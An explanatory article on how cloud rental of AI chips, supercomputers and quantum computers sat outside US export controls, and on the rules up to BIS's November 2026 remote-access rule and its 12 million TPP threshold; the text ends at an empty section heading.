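# Renting supercomputers and quantum computers through the cloud as a way around hardware export controls

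## How hardware export controls work and how computing power is rented

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology can be supplied to certain places or users, or for certain uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the fastest AI chips and the computers that contain them, and since September 2024 to quantum computers. Unlike most controlled goods, a computer can be used remotely. Anyone with a login and a network connection can run a program on a machine on another continent. Cloud providers sell this access by the hour or by the job, so an organisation barred from buying a machine has often been free to rent time on one.

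The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers hardware export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). For years BIS treated computer rental as a service outside the EAR. *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an early case in which iFlytek, a partly state-owned Chinese voice recognition company, could not buy Nvidia's A100 chips after October 2022 but could still rent access to them through third parties.

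A new rule partly changed the law on 19 November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, suppliers need a licence to supply AI chips and servers when they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS (2026) said the rule aims to align protections on remote access with the existing controls on physical shipment. The rule does not list quantum computers, or supercomputers that run on ordinary processors alone. How much that omission matters depends on how much restricted users rent, whether a weapons programme would trust a rented machine, whether providers can tell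 what their customers are computing, and how useful quantum services have become.

### What a control attaches to

BIS's *Part 732*, the chapter of the EAR that explains exporters' obligations step by step, starts from five facts about a transaction: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

An exporter classifies an item by finding its entry on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number, the ECCN. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090. For most entries, the exporter takes the stated reason for control, such as national security, and looks it up on a chart of countries. If the cell for that reason and destination contains an X, the exporter needs a licence unless an exception applies. Goods without an entry go into a residual class called EAR99, and most of these can be exported without a licence.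 Up to this point, according to a plain-language guide (BIS, 2020), only the item's technical parameters and destination matter.

Whether an item needs a licence also depends on who will receive it and how they will use it. An office computer needs no licence for most destinations, but it does need one if the exporter knows that it will help to design a nuclear weapon. This kind of requirement is called an end-use control, and it applies whatever the item's classification. The fifth fact is conduct related to the item. BIS's examples are contracting, financing and freight forwarding for a weapons proliferation project.

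U.S. export controls apply almost entirely to items. The exporter has to determine whether an item has moved out of the United States (an export), from one foreign country to another (a reexport), or from one holder to another within a country (a transfer). The main exception is that "U.S. persons", including American companies, who support programmes for weapons of mass destruction may need a licence even for services, though generally only if they know what they are contributing to.

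American goods remain subject to the EAR after they leave the United States. Foreign-made goods are also subject to it if they contain more than a set share of controlled American content or are the direct product of certain American technology. A server in Osaka or Johor can therefore remain under US export controls for as long as it exists, but logging in to it from a third country does not count as receiving an item.

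### Which computers, and why

Governments have long controlled exports of fast computers. An older entry on the US list, 4A003, covers high-performance computers based on their speed at arithmetic on 64-bit numbers (FP64), which most physics simulation needs. Most AI work can use shorter numbers, so the chips best suited to it need a different measure. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) therefore created two new entries, 3A090 for the chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. It also added an end-use control on items for supercomputers in China. BIS reviews most license applications for items under the two new entries with a presumption of denial.

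BIS's stated reasons were mainly military. It wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers "to improve calculations in weapons design and testing", including for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, as well as for signals intelligence, jamming and the surveillance of its citizens. The concern about nuclear weapons predates the AI boom. In 2015 BIS put four Chinese organisations on its Entity List, a register of foreign parties that face extra licence requirements, over supercomputers that it believed were used in nuclear explosive work.

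Weapons simulation and AI training can run on quite different hardware. The world's fastest publicly ranked supercomputer, LineShine in Shenzhen, has no AI accelerators, 翁 (2026) reported in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* for the Chinese news site Guancha. It runs on Chinese-designed general-purpose processors (CPUs). A control that covers only AI chips can therefore miss a machine that excels at FP64 arithmetic.

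The US placed worldwide export controls on quantum computers in September 2024, under entry 4A906, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing and Quantum Computing Items*. These machines calculate with qubits, physical systems such as single atoms or superconducting circuits that follow the laws of quantum mechanics. BIS's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) justified the controls by citing the military applications of such technologies and a growing need "to regulate their movement". The announcement did not mention the best-known worry, code-breaking. A large and reliable enough quantum computer could factor the big numbers on which much public-key encryption depends. The US standards institute NIST has already approved replacement encryption methods.

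### What a cloud customer rents

Cloud computing lets a customer use someone else's chips over the internet, without physical access to them. The industry offers three kinds of service, and an engineer simulating airflow around a wing could use any of them. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), she rents raw machines and installs her own simulation code. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider manages the operating system and the tools for running jobs, and she supplies her program and data. With software as a service (SaaS), she enters the wing's dimensions into a finished airflow program in her web browser. How much the provider knows about her work depends on the service. An IaaS provider can see that a machine is busy without knowing what the code does, while a SaaS provider supplies the program and handles every input.

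Most cloud services use software to split one physical server into several virtual machines, which different customers use at the same time. A "bare-metal" customer instead rents the entire server and controls nearly all the software on it, so the provider has less of its own software on the machine to observe the customer's work.

Cloud supercomputing differs from ordinary cloud computing mainly in the network between the servers. An online shop running on a hundred servers can send each shopper to a different one, and the servers rarely need to exchange data. A simulation of an explosion divides space into millions of cells and spreads them across the servers. After each small step in simulated time, every server must send the values at the edges of its region to its neighbours, and if the network is slow, the processors sit idle. Providers of cloud supercomputing therefore put the servers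 close together, connect them with high-speed links that customers pay for along with the chips, and add scheduling software that starts one job on all the servers at once.

Quantum computing as a service follows the same pattern. The customer writes a circuit, a list of operations on qubits, and sends it to a platform, which rewrites it for a particular device, runs it and returns the results. Internet and Technology Law's *Quantum‑as‑a‑Service*, a guide for companies that sign such contracts, stresses two differences from conventional cloud computing. The devices drift, so operators recalibrate them often, and the outputs are probabilistic, so each job is repeated many times (in "shots") and the customer has to treat the results statistically. The platform is sometimes a broker for another firm's machine, as when a customer reaches Quantinuum's trapped-ion computers through Microsoft's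 Azure Quantum. The guide also advises customers to treat their circuits and run logs as trade secrets, because the steps, settings and problem size may be enough for someone else to copy the method.

### One rental, from chip to customer

Suppose an engineering firm in a D:5 country wants ten servers, each with eight chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, for two weeks.

The chain begins with a chip maker in California, which designs the chips, pays a foundry in Taiwan to make them and sells them to a server builder in Taiwan. The builder mounts them in servers with ordinary processors, memory and network cards, and sells the servers to a cloud operator for delivery in Japan. Ownership passes with each sale, and physical hardware crosses each border. Export rules apply fully at this stage because there is an item with an export classification, a destination and a recipient. The chip maker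 and the builder know what they sold, to whom and where it went, but they normally learn nothing about the programs it will run.

In Japan the servers go into a building that belongs to a data centre owner. Under a colocation contract, the usual name for this arrangement, the owner leases out floor space, power and cooling, and the servers remain the operator's property. The owner can measure electricity use and perhaps the volume of network traffic. That shows how hard the machines are working and very little about the task. (A large provider may own both the building and the servers, which removes one link from the chain.)

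The cloud operator is best placed to see how rented machines are used, because it owns the hardware, runs the management software and keeps records of which account used which machines, for how long and from which network addresses. Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that providers generally say they do not monitor customers' workloads, partly to protect privacy, but that they are technically able to.

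Our firm deals with a reseller in a fourth country and has no contract with the operator. The reseller owns no hardware. It buys machine time in bulk and sells it in smaller amounts. The operator can see the machines but may know only the reseller, while the reseller knows the customer's bank and the name the customer gave. The two companies are under separate legal systems, and neither has full information about both the machines and the customer unless they share records.

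Finally, the customer's engineers log in and upload a simulation program and a file describing the shape of an aircraft part, both of which cross the border into Japan. The servers run the simulation for two weeks, and the engineers download tables of pressures and temperatures back across the border. They then delete their files, and the reseller sends an invoice. No hardware has moved since the builder delivered the servers. The customer has the output of 80 controlled chips without ever possessing them, so it cannot take them apart to study them, sell them, or keep using them once the contract ends.

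### What renting cannot supply

A missile or drone that must find its own target needs a processor on board. Tan argues that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions still require physical chips, whereas the cloud is more than sufficient for training frontier AI models and for intelligence analysis. The simulations that engineers use to design a warhead or an airframe can also, in principle, run anywhere in the world.

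A tenant also has no guarantee of access. The operator can close an account in minutes, and a government can force it to. Morrison Foerster explains that under the November 2026 rule, data centres already providing significant computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau must obtain a licence within 90 days (by 17 February 2027) to continue, or "face future export restrictions". Someone who owns a machine can keep using it through any such change until it breaks.

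Renting also makes it harder to keep work secret, because the files sit on someone else's disks while the job runs. If the operator is American, US intelligence agencies have a legal way to get them. Tan notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information on foreigners abroad from US cloud providers, and he thinks this is the most likely reason Chinese companies seem to prefer data centres in third countries. Some newer chips can encrypt data even while processing it, which limits what an operator can read, but the operator can still see how many machines an account used and for how long.

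### Cloud machines in the supercomputer rankings

The TOP500 list, which ranks the world's fastest publicly reported systems twice a year, gives some evidence that rented machines are in the same class as the national supercomputers that worry governments. Its test, HPL, measures how quickly a machine solves an enormous set of linear equations in FP64. Speeds are given in petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second). The speeds below come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), which covers the June list, and from 翁, who reports that the top ten kept their places in November.

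| System | Where | Rank, November 2026 | HPL speed (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | National Supercomputing Centre, Shenzhen | 1 | 2,198 |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, US | 2 | 1,809 |
| Eagle | Microsoft Azure cloud, US | 7 | 561 |
| Fugaku | RIKEN research institute, Japan | 9 | 442 |
| Slowest system on the list | | 500 | 2.9 |

Eagle is the clearest example of a supercomputer in the cloud. Microsoft built it in its Azure cloud with Nvidia H100 chips and high-speed InfiniBand links. Its TOP500 entry gives the model name as "NDv5", which is also the name of a class of machine that Azure rents to customers. TOP500's *Microsoft Azure* shows that Eagle entered the list at No. 3 in November 2023, so it has dropped only four places in three years. It is about a quarter as fast as LineShine and nearly 200 times as fast as the slowest system on the list.

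The figure is for the whole machine working on one problem, but a customer normally rents only part of it. HPL also overstates the practical speed of every machine on the list. On HPCG, a test with the irregular memory traffic typical of many physics simulations, LineShine reaches 22 petaflops, one per cent of its HPL speed. Eagle was not in the HPCG top ten in June 2026, though Microsoft may never have submitted a result.

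But a part can be large enough to qualify for the TOP500 list of supercomputers. Samsung's SSC-24 Energy Module, a small H100 system on the June 2026 list, reached 3.82 petaflops while drawing 69 kilowatts. TOP500 gives it 11,200 cores, which matches ten servers of eight chips each, counting 132 cores per H100 and 64 per server for the ordinary processors. The engineering firm's imaginary order is the same size, and with a fast enough network it would have qualified for the list in November 2026.

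Besides Microsoft, the cloud companies with ranked machines include Nebius and Core42, two sellers of AI computing, according to *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026). The ranking probably misses most of what cloud companies own, because submission is voluntary. Only 27 new systems joined in November 2026, the fewest since the list began in 1993, according to 翁, and the list's organisers say that more and more new hardware is going into large AI clusters. The research group Epoch AI, cited by 翁, estimates the world's AI computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one H100 chip. By the same core arithmetic, Eagle has about 14,400 of those chips, roughly a thousandth of the total.

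## Why renting a machine did not count as an export

Until November 2026, companies that could not buy controlled US chips could legally rent them, because of how the EAR define an export. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export mainly as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States" of an item, which can be a commodity, software or technology. Technology here means information for making or using something, such as a blueprint or a manual. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export". An American firm that shows a controlled blueprint to a Chinese engineer on a work visa in its Texas office has exported it to China. CustomsMobile's *§ 734.14* defines a reexport similarly.

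Computing time fits this definition badly, because only data crosses the border when a customer in Shanghai runs a program on a server in Virginia. Villasenor (2016), in a Brookings Institution paper, saw an "inherent tension" between the cloud, which is meant to free people from tracking where their data goes, and export rules, which depend on such tracking. The EAR did not discuss cloud computing directly, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) pointed out, so companies asked BIS how the rules applied to them. BIS replied in three letters, known as advisory opinions.

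### The three advisory opinions

A company that sold computing time on large pools of machines sent BIS the first request in October 2008. Customers stored data or ran ready-made programs on the machines, and the company said it could not see which applications they ran. It asked five questions, which BIS (2009) answered the following January.

The company first asked whether its service was subject to the EAR. BIS said no, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". If the provider sent the customer controlled software, or unpublished manuals and technical advice on how to use the service, the rules would apply to those but not to the computing itself. In answer to another question, BIS wrote that the provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

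The company also asked who exports the results. A simulation run in Virginia produces files that leave the United States when a foreign customer downloads them. BIS decided that the provider is not the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit. But a customer abroad cannot be the exporter either, BIS added, because the EAR reserve that term for someone in the United States. Under the opinion, then, there is no exporter unless the provider acts as the customer's agent. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) concluded that BIS had put the burden of compliance on the user rather than the provider. That makes sense for an American manufacturer that uploads its own controlled designs, but BIS would find it much harder to enforce the rules against a user in Shanghai.

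Another question concerned a limit on remote access already in the EAR. At the time, an exception called APP let exporters ship some fast computers without individual licences, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use them "either physically or computationally". BIS confirmed that this condition still applied to a machine that a cloud provider had received under the exception. It then waived the condition for services that spread work across many machines, where nobody could tell which customer was using which machine, because the condition would have affected other machines in the same pool. That reason is weaker for a modern AI cluster, whose operator can assign particular servers to a customer.

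The second opinion, from January 2011, dealt with the provider's own staff. Customers sometimes put controlled technology on a provider's machines, where foreign network administrators might see it. BIS said the provider was not making deemed exports to these employees, because it was not an exporter. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) found this reasoning faulty, because giving a foreign national access to controlled technology is a deemed export even if nothing is exported in the ordinary sense, which is why the rules call it "deemed". The post also complained that BIS had not addressed whether the customers who put the data there were liable.

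In 2014 BIS extended the reasoning to software. A company had asked about a "cloud-based storefront", where customers use a program on the provider's server without downloading it. Its example was encryption software that needed a licence for export to certain foreign governments. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that the software was not being exported, so no licence was needed even if those governments used it, but warned that technology might still be exported in the process. In *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins credits this opinion with letting the software-as-a-service industry grow without treating each customer interaction as a possible export.

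A foreign customer could therefore use American hardware and software that it could not lawfully receive, as long as both stayed with the provider. The United States kept this interpretation when it restricted AI chips in 2022. Export controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where exporting the chips would need a licence, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

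This was a fairly thin legal basis for a large industry. Latham & Watkins stress that the opinions depend on specific facts, focus on providers, and were never a full set of rules for the cloud. BIS warned in the 2009 letter that different facts could lead to different obligations, and a customer installing its own simulation code on dedicated servers is quite different from the service that the company described in 2008. One question behind the proposed Remote Access Security Act is whether BIS could have changed its interpretation on its own or needed new powers from Congress.

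### Rules that could still apply to a rental

Even before November 2026, a cloud provider could violate the EAR. Several rules covered things connected to the rental, such as the sale of the chips or the files a customer uploaded, and one covered the service itself. Three of the six rules below depended on what somebody knew, and the other three on what was supplied or who received it.

| Rule | What it controlled | What triggered it |
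|---|---|---|
| Software and technology controls | Controlled files that cross a border or reach a foreign national | The file's classification and destination, whatever its use |
| End-use controls on items | Supply of the chips | Knowledge of a nuclear, missile, chemical, biological or military-intelligence use |
| Limits on US persons | Services and other support | Knowledge that the support will help with one of those uses |
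| Entity List | Supply of items to a listed party | The recipient's identity |
| Headquarters rule of 2023 | Supply of advanced chips to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5 | The recipient's ownership |
| BIS guidance of May 2025 | Supply of chips, or support by US persons, for AI training | Knowledge that the training is for a company from Macau or a D:5 country, and that the model has a weapons of mass destruction or military-intelligence use |

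The limits on US persons were the most direct. BIS's *Part 772* defines US persons as US citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. A US person needed a licence for any "contract, service, or employment" that they knew would directly assist missile work in or by a country in Group D:4, a list of countries of missile concern that includes China. They also needed one to assist work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. BIS said in 2009 that cloud computing was a service of this kind, so a provider could need a licence even though its service was outside the EAR. The limits also cover nuclear explosives, and BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) added military intelligence.

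Much military work falls outside these categories. Simulating a tank's armour, for instance, involves no weapon of mass destruction and probably no intelligence service. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed extending the limits to cover support for military end users, military production and intelligence agencies in general. In May 2025, BIS's guidance on AI training still referred only to weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence.

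Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen, as well as certainty. A provider that cannot see its customers' programs will still rarely meet that standard, and the 2009 opinion did not require it to look at them. However, BIS forbids companies to "self-blind", meaning to avoid learning facts that would require them to get a licence. A provider takes a legal risk if it ignores a customer's refusal to explain what it wants the machines for, but it has a better defence if it simply never monitors workloads, especially if that is normal in the industry.

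The controls on files mattered more to American users than to Chinese ones. A US company that sends a controlled turbine design to a server abroad has exported technology. In 2016 BIS created an exemption for unclassified files with end-to-end encryption, as long as the sender does not intentionally store them in a D:5 country. Latham & Watkins explain that the exemption covers sending and storing files, and that an export occurs only when someone gives a foreign person the means to read them. The exemption is less useful for simulations, because a computer normally has to decrypt a file to work on it. A Chinese company's own design, uploaded to a server in Malaysia, would usually not be subject to US controls. If the company used a server in Virginia, the design would become subject to the EAR on arrival, because everything in the United States is.

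The Entity List was also weaker against rentals than against sales, because it restricts the supply of items to listed parties and renting supplied no item. iFlytek, the voice recognition company that rented access to A100 chips, had been on the list since 2019. US sanctions, by contrast, cover services as well as goods. According to the 2009 opinion, the Treasury might require a licence for some customers and destinations. American providers generally could not sell computing time to Iran or North Korea, so the gap in export controls mattered most for China.

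*BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing*, published on 13 May 2025, applied these older rules to AI. It described three activities that might need a licence: supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider, transferring chips that a provider already held, and giving support as a US person. Each involved training AI models for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. But a licence was needed only if the party also knew that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so knowing that a Chinese company was training a powerful general-purpose model was not enough.

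The statement did more than repeat existing rules. It warned chip sellers that a buyer's customers could matter, and BIS said it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training such models "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". That threat may have mattered more than the licence requirement to a data centre in Malaysia, which needs a steady supply of American chips. But the statement covered only AI training, so physics simulations remained under the general rules on weapons work.

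### Three rentals in Malaysia

A hypothetical example shows how these rules worked together. In the summer of 2026, a company headquartered in China wants to use H100 chips at a data centre in Malaysia.

A company headquartered in a D:5 country could not avoid the controls by having its Malaysian subsidiary buy the chips. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the company receiving them is elsewhere. After BIS dropped a broader rule in 2025, some exporters doubted whether this requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May that it did, but let genuine data centre operators continue using chips they already had. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) advised exporters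 to check who ultimately owned their customers, wherever those customers operated.

A Malaysian-owned operator, however, could buy the chips without a licence and rent them out. The Chinese company might then become its customer.

**A shopping model.** The company trains a model that recommends products to online shoppers. No licence was required for the rental, even if the operator knew exactly who the tenant was and what the model did. The chip seller could know it too. The May 2025 guidance described the first half of this situation, training for a company from a D:5 country, but there was no weapons or intelligence use to complete it. (The November 2026 rule also exempts commercial recommender systems.)

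Suppose the company runs a simulation with its own code and does not tell the operator what the code does. The operator sees only that the servers are busy and the invoice is paid. The law did not require a licence or an inspection of the code, and an operator with no reason for suspicion did not break the knowledge-based rules, even if the work turned out to be for a missile. But if the company's staff logged in with e-mail addresses from a rocket institute, the operator might be aware of a "high probability" of missile work and would need to ask questions before continuing. Without such warning signs, the United States could do little except add the company to the Entity List after learning of the work some other way.

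If the company tells an American operator that it is designing a missile for the Chinese military, it is illegal for the operator to provide the service without a licence. This is true even though the machines are in Malaysia, because the restriction covers missile work "in or by" a D:4 country. An American engineer working for a Malaysian operator would also need a licence to help if the engineer knew about the missile.

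The law was less clear for a Malaysian operator with no American staff involved. The limits on US persons would not apply to it, but its chips would still be subject to the EAR. If the operator had planned the missile work when it bought the chips, and the seller knew, the sale would have needed a licence. If the tenant arrived later, BIS would have had to treat the change as an in-country transfer, which its May 2025 guidance defines as a change in an item's "end use or end user". Under that definition, switching a server from shopping models to missile design could count as a transfer even though the server never moves. The operator could reply that BIS had called computing time a service since 2009, and that a tenant who never holds the chips has received nothing.

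BIS's argument seems to fit the definition, and the 2009 opinion did not discuss in-country transfers. But a prosecution based on it would have been risky, because BIS had long told the industry that renting was outside the rules. Past rentals are still in dispute. Morrison Foerster write that the November 2026 rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre deployments that gave remote access to companies from D:5 countries and Macau.

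The three rentals might use identical machines for the same length of time and at the same price. The second and third differed only in what the operator knew.

### Earlier attempts to narrow the gap

The US government took several partial steps before the rule of November 2026. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer rules that would require American IaaS providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make sure that their foreign resellers did the same, and report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal relied on emergency economic powers against cyber threats, so it did not have to treat a rental as an export. It would not have required a licence for ordinary rentals, and it would not have applied to the Malaysian operator in the example unless that operator resold an American company's service.

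The Biden administration went further a year later with the AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025. The rule introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and controlled the export of closed AI models' weights, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a closed model is one whose developer does not publish them. The rule affected renting in two ways. Certain buyers had to certify that they would not pass the chips on, including by giving others access through IaaS. The controls on weights applied to what a customer might take away from a rented machine. A finished model is a file that can cross a border, so BIS could control its export without first deciding that computing time was an item.

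Companies were to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, but BIS announced two days earlier that it would not enforce it. In November 2026, BIS issued a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which formally rescinded the earlier rule. BIS noted there that the earlier rule had "never been enforced", so its cloud provisions were never really tested.

The third step was part of a decision to loosen the controls. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set a limit on memory bandwidth and a ceiling of 21,000 for total processing performance (TPP), which scales a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it handles. For each chip model, the total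 computing power exported to China and Macau could not exceed half of what US customers had received, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples from each shipment.

Many of the other conditions concerned remote users. The exporter had to confirm that no military or weapons end user, and nobody on the Entity List, would get remote access to the chips. It also had to send BIS the Chinese buyer's procedures for checking customers. If the buyer planned to rent out the chips as IaaS, the exporter had to name every intended remote user that was located in, or had a parent company in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. The buyer could not pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone outside the list without BIS's permission. It also could not let a barred party remotely use an algorithm trained on the chips.

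BIS had returned to controlling remote access through a condition on the hardware, a method it had waived for cloud services in 2009. The condition no longer depended on whether a rental was an export, because the exporter accepted it in return for the licence. It was harder to enforce, though. BIS said it would routinely check the certifications, but much of the information had to come from the Chinese buyer, which would know its own tenants far better than an American exporter could.

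The conditions also applied only to chips sold to China and Macau under the new policy. BIS would still presume a refusal if a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia wanted to buy the same chips. A Malaysian-owned data centre needed neither a licence nor a list of remote users to buy them, so for most of 2026 the United States required less information about the remote users of an H200 in Malaysia than about those of one in Shanghai.

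## Rules that now reach rented computing

The November 2026 rule requires a licence for large computing rentals outside the United States. Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to a Malaysian-owned data centre, whoever its customers are. A data centre that already has its chips may need its own licence before it starts renting them to Chinese companies.

BIS issued the rule but did not write it. It credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen anyone else write a BIS rule. BIS still decides on the licence applications, so the rule's effect depends heavily on the agency.

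### A licence for the chips

The new section 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the supplier has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. The rental itself is still legally a service, but BIS has made it one of the end uses for which the chips need a licence, as it did long ago with nuclear weapons design. Some news reports, such as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), describe the rule more broadly, as treating remote access as an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's old position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it.

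According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement covers chips under entry 3A090 (except high-bandwidth memory, which has its own line there) and computers under 4A090, along with their software and technology. It also covers certain products whose classification ends in ".z". BIS uses that suffix for products that meet the definition of an advanced AI chip or computer but belong under another entry, often because they encrypt data. Without the suffix, a server's encryption features could exempt it from the control.

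The usual allowance for a small share of American content does not apply here. If a company in Taiwan builds a covered American chip into its own server, the chip is still subject to the rules, however small its share of the server's value.

Section 744.24 also applies to suppliers who do not know of a weapons or military-intelligence use, unlike the May 2025 guidance. It is not limited to AI training, so it covers a physics simulation on the same chips. The supplier's duty depends on who the customer is, who owns it and how much computing power it gets. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people or companies in D:5 countries or Macau. An operator that never looked at its customers' programs had a good defence under the older rules, but not looking at programs is no defence when the duty depends on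 ownership.

The control also covers indirect access, so selling through a reseller to a Chinese customer does not remove the need for a licence, although it does make it harder to prove what the operator knew. If a reseller books 1,000 H100s and never names its customers, the operator may honestly not know that a Chinese company is using all of them. But an operator that avoids asking still runs the risk of "self-blinding" described above.

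### Later customers, linked sites and exempt work

Data centre operators often buy chips long before they know who will rent them. If an operator buys chips for local customers and starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold a year later, the rule treats the change as a transfer, and the owner, operator or "other party making the transfer" needs a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even if whoever now holds the chips had no part in the original sale. For large rentals from now on, the rule settles the argument over the hypothetical Malaysian operator whose tenant arrived after the chips did.

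The 12 million threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which are facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot stay under it by spreading a customer's chips over two buildings on the same network. Morrison Foerster suggest that companies with several sites consider separating the machines that serve D:5 customers from those that serve everyone else.

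That advice points to an uncertainty about shared pools. Suppose a Chinese customer never uses more than 500 H100s at once, but the scheduling software can place its jobs on any of 10,000. BIS could count only the 500 in use, or all 10,000 on the ground that the customer has access to them. Putting D:5 customers on separate machines would at least give the operator a number it can defend.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees, on the grounds that they "do not pose the same national security threat". This is the only part of the control that depends on what a customer computes. An operator relying on the exemption would need some basis for believing that the customer is running a recommender system, because the customer could switch to training a language model on the same chips without any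 change that the operator would see in the hardware.

When a licence is necessary, BIS decides case by case, with no presumption either way. In 2022, by contrast, it applied a presumption of denial to the most advanced chips for China. BIS can therefore approve rentals with conditions, and the same text could support a near-total ban or a fairly generous system of supervised rentals.

Existing data-centre suppliers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep serving D:5 customers above the threshold. An application still pending on that date would not be enough. Chips already in transit on 19 November got a shorter grace period. According to AIAIAI.FYI, they have until 21 December 2026 to arrive, and Morrison Foerster notes that this relief has conditions.

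### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

TPP measures how fast a chip can do the multiplications and additions that make up most AI work. The technical notes to entry 3A090 define it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Chip makers count these as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the data sheet. The bit length is the length of the numbers the chip multiplies. Including it makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable, so a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both. If the scores differ, the highest is used.

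Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That speed assumes "sparsity", a technique for skipping some of the zeros in a calculation. The TPP formula uses the ordinary, or dense, speed, which is half as high. The H100's TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. To calculate aggregate TPP, exporters add up the TPP of each chip, according to BIS's instructions for licence applications, which CustomsMobile reproduces.

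The table applies the formula to Nvidia's published speeds. Blackwell is the generation of chips after the H100, and each rack in the table holds 72 Blackwell chips.

| Hardware | Dense speed per chip (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Smallest number above 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 758 chips |
| B200 chip | 4,500 at 8 bits | 36,000 | 334 chips |
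| GB200 rack | 5,000 at 8 bits | 2.88 million | 5 racks |
| GB300 rack | 15,000 at 4 bits | 4.32 million | 3 racks |

The threshold is low by industry standards. Epoch AI estimates that the world has more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power, so the threshold, equivalent to 758 H100s, is about one twenty-thousandth of the total. Microsoft's Eagle, with roughly 14,400 H100s, is about 19 times the threshold. The roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips that the Chinese company INF Tech rented in Indonesia would have been seven or eight times the threshold.

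A customer can still do a lot with 757 H100s. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported using 2.79 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. At that rate, 757 chips would need about five months. V3 was among the best open models two years ago, but leading companies now train with far more computing power. BIS wants to keep D:5 companies below the level needed for "training or running" advanced models, and the threshold probably restricts work on frontier models more than work on smaller ones.

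TPP also measures speed, so it doesn't count how long a rental lasts. A company that rents 757 H100s for a year gets far more computing done than one that rents 1,000 for a week, but only the shorter rental crosses the threshold.

In the three hypothetical rentals in Malaysia, section 744.24 applies if the Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s, or 15.8 million TPP, but not if it rents 500. With 1,000 chips, its shopping model is still exempt, but its undisclosed simulation needs a licence even if the operator doesn't know what the code does. An American operator already needed a licence for the missile work, and now a Malaysian operator with no American staff needs one too. With 500 chips, all three cases fall under the older rules, with their uncertainties.

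### Chip sales to five more countries

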